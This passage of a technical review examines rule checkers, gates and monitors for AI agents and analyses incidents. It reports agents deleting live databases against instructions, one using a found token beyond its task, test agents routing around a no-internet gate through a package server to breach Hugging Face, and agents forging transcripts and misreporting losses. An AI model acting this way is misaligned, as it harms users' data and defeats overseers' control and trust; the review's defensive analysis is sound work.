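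*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, November 2026) explains why OpenShell is replacing its own policy format with Cedar. Raman's reasons include that comparisons between Cedar policies are decidable, that Cedar is an open standard, and that it offers a path to temporal policies, which could depend on what the agent did earlier.

### Google's semantic governance

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a service that uses a language model as a judge of an agent's tool calls. Companies write rules in plain English, and the service does not translate them into a formal language. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to the judge model with the rules and the conversation. The judge model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it breaks a rule. If the call fails either check, the gateway removes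 it and returns an explanation.

One of Google's examples is a rule against automated refunds of more than $75. The overview says the service "will reject" a refund of $89, but a language model makes that decision, so the rejection isn't guaranteed. A Cedar rule would compare the two numbers exactly.

The judge is more useful for questions that no exact rule covers. In another example, a user asks for a summary of their calendar, and the agent tries to send an email. The judge can recognise that the email doesn't fit the request, even if nobody has written a rule about calendars. It can also consider earlier turns of the conversation, but those may include text from an attacker, which could influence the judge as well as the agent.

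The service covers only agents that call a supported model provider without streaming the answer piece by piece, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. Google presents it as an addition to ordinary access controls. The gateway also accepts other companies' checkers, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, so a company could use an exact rule to check the amount and the judge to assess the user's intent.

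Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a framework that uses the Z3 solver to prove properties of rules in CEL, Google's language for short logical conditions. One stated purpose is to check policies that AI agents write, since an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests and get other cases wrong.

### Previews of infrastructure and network changes

Many companies describe their servers, databases and firewalls in configuration files and use a tool to change the real systems to match. Terraform, a common tool of this kind, first compares the files with its record of the real systems and lists what it would create, change or delete. A separate program, such as Open Policy Agent, can test this list against rules before Terraform changes anything. An agent can then edit the files freely, as long as every change to the real systems goes through this check.

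Suppose a rule forbids firewalls from opening the database to the whole internet, and an agent's edit would add a firewall entry for 0.0.0.0/0, the range that covers every address. The entry appears in the preview, so the program rejects the change.

But if the address range depends on something Terraform has yet to create, the preview shows only "known after apply" in its place. A rule that searches for 0.0.0.0/0 then finds no match and passes the change. To be sound, the rule has to reject unknown ranges, including many that would turn out to be harmless.

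A preview lists changes to resources, but not all their consequences. It can show that Terraform will replace a database, but not which customer records will disappear with the old one. It doesn't show what a setup script will do on a new server, or which other teams' programs will stop working. If the cloud provider rejects the fifth of ten changes, the first four remain in place. Someone may also change the real system by hand after the preview.

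Computing the preview can have side effects. A Terraform configuration can include an "external data source", a program that Terraform runs to look up a value while it prepares the preview. An agent that writes the configuration could use such a program to act before any rule has been tested, so the preview should run in a sandbox without powerful credentials.

Network engineers can check changes more thoroughly with Batfish, an open-source tool that reads the configuration files of all the routers and works out where they would send every possible packet. A packet's addresses, ports and protocol take up 104 bits, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, so Batfish analyses them in large groups. It can show, for example, that no packet from the guest Wi-Fi will reach the payroll server after a change. This assumes that its model matches how the routers' software actually behaves. Batfish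 doesn't predict congestion, or what happens while some routers have the new configuration and others still have the old one.

### Published results

Neha Rungta of AWS reported in 2022 that the company's system for checking access policies answered a billion solver queries a day. The method is therefore fast enough for routine use, but the figure doesn't measure how many leaks the system prevented.

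The evidence for Greenlight so far consists of a product description and companies' plans to use it. According to Pogorelec, Delta Air Lines plans to verify that its agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit technology, wants to check its agents against lenders' rules. Neither company has reported results.

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for a related service, but that figure is for checking a chatbot's answers, not an agent's actions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to unambiguous translations from ordinary language into logic. That condition excludes many of the hardest cases. In An and colleagues' tests of the same service, about one approval in 18 was wrong.

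NVIDIA's product page and Google's overview describe what their systems are meant to do but give no rates of missed violations or wrongly blocked calls. Anthropic has published both rates for the LLM judge in Claude Code.

The best outcome figure comes from network changes. It measures failures in a working network, unlike a count of solver queries or a proof about a policy. In 2020, Fangdan Ye and colleagues described Hoyan, a checker that Alibaba ran on all critical configuration changes to its global network. They reported that Hoyan helped cut the failure rate of network updates by more than half in 2019. They also had to correct Hoyan's model after finding roughly ten ways in which routers behaved differently from its predictions. The failure-rate figure compares one period with another, so other improvements may have contributed, and it predates AI agents.

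## Incidents and what a sound check would have stopped

Incidents show whether anyone had installed a check, and where, while experiments measure how well a check works once installed. Three of the four cases below involve AI agents, and the fourth involves a cryptocurrency wallet. For each case, the table gives the rule that would have forbidden the harm, whether anyone had stated that rule beforehand, whether the action passed through a checkpoint, and whether a checker's world model would have included the harm.

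| Case | Rule | Stated beforehand? | Passed a checkpoint? | Harm in the world model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Change nothing during a freeze | Yes, in the agent's instructions | No | Only with details of the database |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Work on the test system must not delete live data | In part, in the agent's instructions | Yes, but it lacked this rule | Only with a record of what was stored where |
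| Hugging Face, 2026 | No internet access | Yes, and a gate enforced it | Only direct attempts did | No |
| Wallet preview, 2025 | Do not lose the user's money | Yes, it was the preview's purpose | Yes | Not at the time of the check |

### Replit: a rule without a gate

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app this way and declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. The agent then deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and about as many company records.

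A file of standing instructions told Replit's agent to make no changes without explicit permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The model received all of this only as text, and no program enforced it. SaaStr says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

A simple gate could have enforced this rule by blocking every write to the database until Lemkin lifted the freeze. It would have been sound without predicting what any command would do.

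Predicting the deletion itself would have been harder. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push`, which contains no word like "delete". *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that "push" commands change a database to match the structure in the program's code, and delete any data that no longer fits. For example, if the code lists only a name and an email address for each customer but the database also holds phone numbers, a push can delete all the phone numbers. To detect this, a validator would have to compare the structure in the code with the structure of the database.

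The validator would also have to identify which database the command would reach. Replit used the same database for testing and for the live app, so a validator built on the assumption that the agent was changing only test data would have approved the command.

According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate the two databases. Replit's documentation now says that changes made during development don't directly modify live data. This separation protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions, although SaaStr points out that it still doesn't enforce a code freeze.

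Some database tools now predict deletions themselves. One is Prisma 8, which Madden works on. It labels each planned change by type, including "destructive". If a plan would destroy data and nobody is there to confirm it, the `db update` command lists the destructive steps instead of running the plan. However, any caller, including an agent, can override this with a flag. Madden describes how error messages in older tools included the flag agents needed, and how one request to change a database's structure ended with 87 deleted tables. Prisma 8's check doesn't meet Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, because an agent can override or bypass it. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the database's password from connecting directly.

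### PocketOS: a gate without the rule

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups in a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, according to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

A Claude-powered Cursor agent was supposed to be working on staging, a separate setup for testing. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that when the agent's credentials didn't work, it found an access token for Railway in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands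 unless someone explicitly asked for them.

Unlike Replit's agent, this one had to pass a check, because Railway accepts such a call only with a valid token. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the token worked across environments and that Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting a volume. The check therefore worked as designed and let the call through. It had no rule that a staging task may delete only storage that staging alone uses.

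Such a rule needs an accurate record of what each volume is for. Let E(v) be the set of environments that use volume v. The rule permits deleting v only if

E(v) = {staging}

The agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. A validator built on the same assumption would have approved the call, but without E(v), a sound validator would have to refuse it because the live system might use the volume.

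A rule that allowed deletion whenever a backup existed would also have passed this call, even though the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Preventing this would require a world model that records where each backup is stored.

Railway was probably the best place for the check because it presumably had a record of which environments used the volume, and it received the call whichever program or token the agent used. A gate inside Cursor would have needed its own up-to-date copy of that record. Crane also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot. Railway's help eventually led to a good outcome for PocketOS, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

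### Hugging Face: a route around the gate

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests without many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that could reach the internet.

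OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got Artifactory to send internet requests for them. They also used it as a message board. They then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had exposed online. They used these credentials and some previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

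The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

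OpenAI had a rule against internet access and a gate that enforced it. On July 9, the gate blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then reached it through Artifactory. A validator that checked only destinations could have been sound for its rule and still have passed every request, because connections to Artifactory were allowed. Its world model would have represented Artifactory as a source of packages, but Artifactory could also forward requests and store messages.

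That made Artifactory part of the trusted computing base, although it was a large product from another company and nobody had proved it correct. A safer design would copy the packages in advance to a store with no outside connection. Agents that took over the store would still have no route to the internet through it. The drawback is that agents could install only the packages someone had thought to copy.

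OpenAI could have recognised the danger at the time. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. After Artifactory broke down on July 4, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found new routes. Blocking known routes could not guarantee that no others remained. Removing Artifactory's own connection would have closed them all.

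OpenAI argues that its LLM judges would have caught the attack, but it was not running them on these tests. In preliminary experiments, the model that reviews risky tool calls in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but they come from replaying an attack OpenAI had already studied. Catching most of the actions may not be enough when agents share whatever works, since one missed action can open a route for hundreds of others.

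The agents also tampered with the records a checker might rely on. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. A validator that read its commands from such a transcript could approve a command that never ran and miss the one that did. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all the alterations were small, obvious tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

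### A wallet preview: the world changed after the check

A cryptocurrency wallet is a program that approves payments on its owner's behalf. Before approving a transaction, many wallets simulate it and show how the owner's balance would change. In January 2025, the security company Scam Sniffer described a theft of about 143 ether, then worth roughly $460,000, from someone whose wallet simulation had shown a small gain.

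The victim had visited a fraudulent website that offered a payment. The transaction called a contract (a program stored on the blockchain) whose settings the attacker controlled. The attacker changed a setting after the preview, and the victim approved the transaction about 30 seconds later.

In simplified form, the transaction sends all 143 ether to the contract, which then consults a switch:

| | Switch | What the contract does | Victim's final balance |
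|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Off | Returns the money with a tiny bonus | Just over 143 |
| Execution | On | Keeps the money | 0 |

The simulation was correct for the state in which it ran. This is a time-of-check gap, which the attacker deliberately exploited.

A sound preview would have to check both positions of the switch. It would detect that the balance could fall to zero and reject the transaction. But many legitimate contracts also depend on values that can change within seconds, such as prices, so this preview would raise many false alarms.

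Making the condition part of the transaction is often better, for example "go through only if I end up with at least 143 ether". The blockchain then tests the condition when the transaction executes and, if it fails, undoes everything except the fee. Trades on cryptocurrency exchanges commonly include a similar limit, which sets the least the buyer will accept. The condition has to be in code that the attacker doesn't control.

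The same idea works for some agent actions. Prisma 8 records the version of a database's structure, and each migration (a planned change to that structure) states the version it starts from. If the versions don't match, the migration doesn't run, which would stop an agent from running a migration planned for one database on another with a different structure. Most emails, payments and calls to outside services offer no such condition, so the gap remains for them.

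### Limits of the evidence

These cases can't show how often gates work, because a deleted database makes the news while a blocked deletion usually leaves only a refusal in a log. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. That would improve the record of failures, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the actions that gates blocked.

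The public accounts are also incomplete. In the Replit case, the evidence for which command ran is the agent's explanation. The same agent told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but he later restored it. A heise online report notes that the app was only a demo, although the data was real. The PocketOS story comes mostly from its founder, Crane, and from what the agent wrote when he asked it to explain itself. A model generates its explanation of a past action afterwards, so the explanation can't substitute for a log of what happened.

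The Hugging Face break-in is much better documented, but OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It limited the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were. OpenAI is therefore the only source on which safeguards would have caught the attack. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and they expect some errors remain.

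It is also easy to name the right rule after the damage, although in the three agent cases people had already forbidden the harmful behaviour, at least in general terms. Hindsight helps more with deciding where the gate should have been and what its world model should have included.

A rule proposed after an incident can fairly be judged by how much ordinary work it would have blocked. Stopping staging tasks from deleting live storage would probably have blocked almost none of PocketOS's ordinary work, and a freeze gate would have blocked only what Lemkin had asked Replit's agent not to do. Cutting Artifactory off from the internet would have blocked more, since agents could no longer have installed packages that nobody had copied in advance. The published accounts don't measure how much work these rules would have blocked.

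## What systematic reviews find tested and untested

Dantas and colleagues published the most systematic review of this field in August 2026 and have revised it since. They asked how accurately language models turn rules into formal specifications, which verification methods exist and how far they scale, whether agents complete tasks safely when unsafe actions are blocked, and how strong the evidence is. They searched six databases between May 20 and 29, 2026, for work published since 2022, found 71 records after removing duplicates, and kept 38 studies.

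### What the 38 studies cover

| Grouping | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Stage | Verification 15, enforcement 10, specification 8, background works and surveys 6 |
| Moment of the check | Before execution 15, during execution 8, afterwards 6, no particular moment 9 |
| Formal method | Temporal logic 13, graphs and automata 4, theorem proving 4, planning languages 3, probability 1 |

Another nine studies rely on heuristics such as LLM judges or safety training. Some studies belong to two groups, so the counts for each stage add up to 39.

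Of the 15 studies counted as checking before execution, only seven check a plan, workflow or policy that an agent would follow. Five others translate sentences into formulas, and three concern proofs about ordinary programs.

Dantas and colleagues judged six of the 38 studies to have a low risk of bias, 14 moderate and 12 high. The other six make no claim that could be rated. The low-risk examples they name are all benchmarks of agent behavior, and none tests a validator.

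### Why most certainty grades are "very low"

To grade the evidence for nine main claims, Dantas and colleagues adapted GRADE, a scale from medicine. "High" means that the reported figure is probably close to the true value, and "very low" means that it is likely to be substantially different. "Moderate" and "low" lie in between. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of these problems:

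- The studies have weaknesses, such as unreleased code or only one family of models.
- Their results conflict.
- The tests differ a lot from real use.
- There is too little data, often because only one study exists.

No claim kept the "high" grade. Two ended at "moderate" and seven at "very low". Each of those seven rests on only one or two studies and has every problem on the list except conflicting results.

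A "very low" grade means only that a claim's numbers will probably change, not that the claim is false. One number has already changed, because the best models now translate problems into PDDL far more accurately than the models in the review did.

The grades are lenient in one respect, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at "low". Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that with a stricter starting point, the two "moderate" claims would also be "low".

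Grading also doesn't correct a claim that misdescribes its evidence. One of the nine claims is that enforcement reduces safe success, an effect called the "verifier tax". In the study cited for this claim, safe success was close to zero even without a verifier. Another system in the review, Agent-C, raised safe success.

### What the review missed

One author, Dantas, screened all the studies for the original review and did not record each decision. In September 2026, the team repeated the searches, and three authors separately screened the titles and abstracts of the 37 records found. They agreed on 32, which is a good rate, but the repeat also exposed gaps in the original search.

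All three authors judged 21 of the records relevant. The review had included ten of these and left out 11, ten of which existed before the original search. The search had therefore found only half of the 20 relevant studies available at the time. This sample is small and not random, but it suggests that the review missed a large share of the eligible work. The three authors would also have excluded three of the 38 studies because they translate language into logic without involving an agent.

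Dantas and colleagues report these problems but did not change the set of 38 studies. Statements such as "only one study uses probability" therefore describe that set, not the whole field.

### Long plans and improvised plans

The review lists ten open problems, six of which concern conditions under which validators have rarely been tested. Since May, researchers have made the most progress on improvised plans, replanning and attacks on validators, and the least on groups of agents and uncertain outcomes.

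According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can take more than 100 and research tasks more than 500. On these longer tasks, validators check single actions or short sequences but prove nothing about the whole task. Longer plans are hard to verify because the number of possible runs multiplies with every branch, an obstacle that another review, *SoK* (2026), also identifies.

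The limit of 30 doesn't apply to every kind of check. VAL was able to confirm a plan of 1,729 steps because a fixed list of actions has only one run to check. AgentProof, a system in the review, checks workflow charts with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but it needs the whole workflow in advance. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy that required human approval.

Newer systems avoid listing every run. *Soteria* proves each sub-plan separately, as Dantas and colleagues had recommended. The proofs about Tether's policy cover runs of any length. This narrows the gap, but *Soteria*'s plans can't contain loops, which many long jobs need.

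Most agents choose their actions as they go. Dantas and colleagues call checking in advance "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and recommend monitoring them instead. That claim is too strong, because *Soteria* verifies a new plan whenever the customer replies.

How much a monitor catches depends on its design. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) compares published designs against eight classes of violation that arise only when permitted actions are combined. Approving each tool call separately covers none, CaMeL covers five and FIDES covers seven. These ratings come from reading the designs, not from running the systems. *guardscope* (2026) cites a finding that intercepting tool calls misses indirect system actions, such as a script starting another program.

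### Several agents and uncertain outcomes

Even when each agent's validator checks that agent's plan correctly, the combined plans can break a rule. Suppose two agents share an account that holds 100 and must never fall below 40. Each plans two transfers of 30, and each validator correctly calculates that its agent's plan leaves 40. If both plans run, the account is overdrawn by 20.

Only two of the 38 studies verify systems with several agents, and both model the group as a single machine. Treating the agents as separate decision-makers is much harder. For example, a verifier might need to check whether some of the agents could together force a bad outcome, whatever the others do. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time if every agent can see the full state of the system, but no algorithm can always do it if agents can't see each other's state but remember everything they have observed.

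A gate doesn't always need that answer. If both agents' transfers go through one gate that tracks the balance, the gate can stop the third transfer without predicting what either agent will do. This works only if someone is responsible for the shared gate. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the specifications of agent communication protocols into formal models and replayed the violations they found on real software. They found that no protocol assigned responsibility for enforcing rules on behaviour that spans several protocols, and their work doesn't fill that gap.

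*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for theorems that would let researchers combine proofs about single agents into a proof about the group.

Uncertain outcomes are a problem because most validators can determine only whether a plan obeys a rule or might break it. A hospital or bank may need to know whether the chance of a violation is below one in 1,000. ProbGuard is the only study in the review that estimates such probabilities. The search missed *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), which describes a similar monitor that learns from an agent's behaviour as it runs. Because that system dates from September 2025, it is an omission from the review, not a sign of recent progress.

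Dantas and colleagues recommend probabilistic monitors for driving, medicine and payments, partly because ProbGuard gave 15.84 seconds of warning. That was its longest warning without false alarms, however, and its shortest left no time to react. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) adds to the theory of runtime guarantees, but a monitor still needs reliable probabilities, and estimating them can take a great many recorded runs.

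### Refusals and attacks on the validator

An agent that can't recover from a refusal may leave a job half finished or keep trying variations of the refused action. Dantas and colleagues found that only Agent-C replaces a blocked call with a permitted one, and that no system in the review produces a verified replacement for the rest of a plan. They suggest that refusals are rare in training, so a refused agent is in an unfamiliar situation and makes more mistakes, which lead to more unfamiliar situations. In the worst case, the number of mistakes would grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the mistakes. None of the 38 studies tests this hypothesis.

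This gap has narrowed since May. In both *Soteria* and *LEANGUARD*, the feedback to the agent identifies the rule it broke, and in *Soteria* it also includes the rest of the agent's plan. However, explanations alone have brought only modest gains.

The sixth gap concerns attacks on the validator instead of the agent. For example, an attacker might plant text that misleads the model that translates rules or fills in facts for the check. Dantas and colleagues found no study that systematically attacked a complete chain from written rule to enforcement. They note that LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails Meta uses in production, still let 1.75% of attacks through on the AgentDojo benchmark.

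Researchers have since begun to attack their own validators. Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent attack their validator, Tether, and repaired the flaws the agent found. These attacks test the enforcement software, but not whether the rules were translated correctly.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 that had released code or data. Attacks on agents through prompts, memory and tools were common in these, but few studies let the attacker adapt to a defence. Only six of the 22 involved several agents.

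### Where the reviews disagree

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Nine focus mainly on risks from groups of agents, more than focus on any other risk. These benchmarks measure whether the groups misbehave, while Dantas and colleagues looked for ways to verify them in advance, so the count doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that this area is neglected. All nine use isolated test environments and give agents a restricted set of tools.

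The two reviews conflict more directly on safe success. Dantas and colleagues credit the verifier-tax study with introducing the measure and say that other benchmarks have not adopted it. Li and colleagues found three benchmarks that already combine safety and success in one score. One of them, ST-WebAgentBench, counts web tasks completed without breaking a policy. On average, these made up less than two-thirds of all completed tasks. In the verifier-tax study, almost none of the completed tasks were safe, so the share of completed tasks that are safe depends heavily on the test. Still, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety.

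They also differ on how much one benchmark can show. One of Dantas and colleagues' two "moderate" claims, that no agent scores above 60% for safety, is based on a single 2024 benchmark of 16 agents. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, had the lowest rate of misconduct under pressure to meet targets but appeared to follow every malicious instruction in AgentDojo.

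The AgentDojo figures need confirmation. Three of the strongest models, including Opus 4.6, have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection. Li and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score counts successful attacks instead of resisted ones, the AgentDojo ranking is reversed and some of the disagreement between the two benchmarks disappears.

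*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) supports their broader point, as it also finds that the choice of benchmark changes the rankings. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot risks in records of agents' actions, a program that always answers "unsafe" beat five of the models.

Old test recordings can't fill all these gaps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied rules about sequences of actions to recorded attacks from existing benchmarks. The rules' usefulness depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the formal language could express. For example, no validator can test a rule about trusted sources on a recording that doesn't show where an account number came from.
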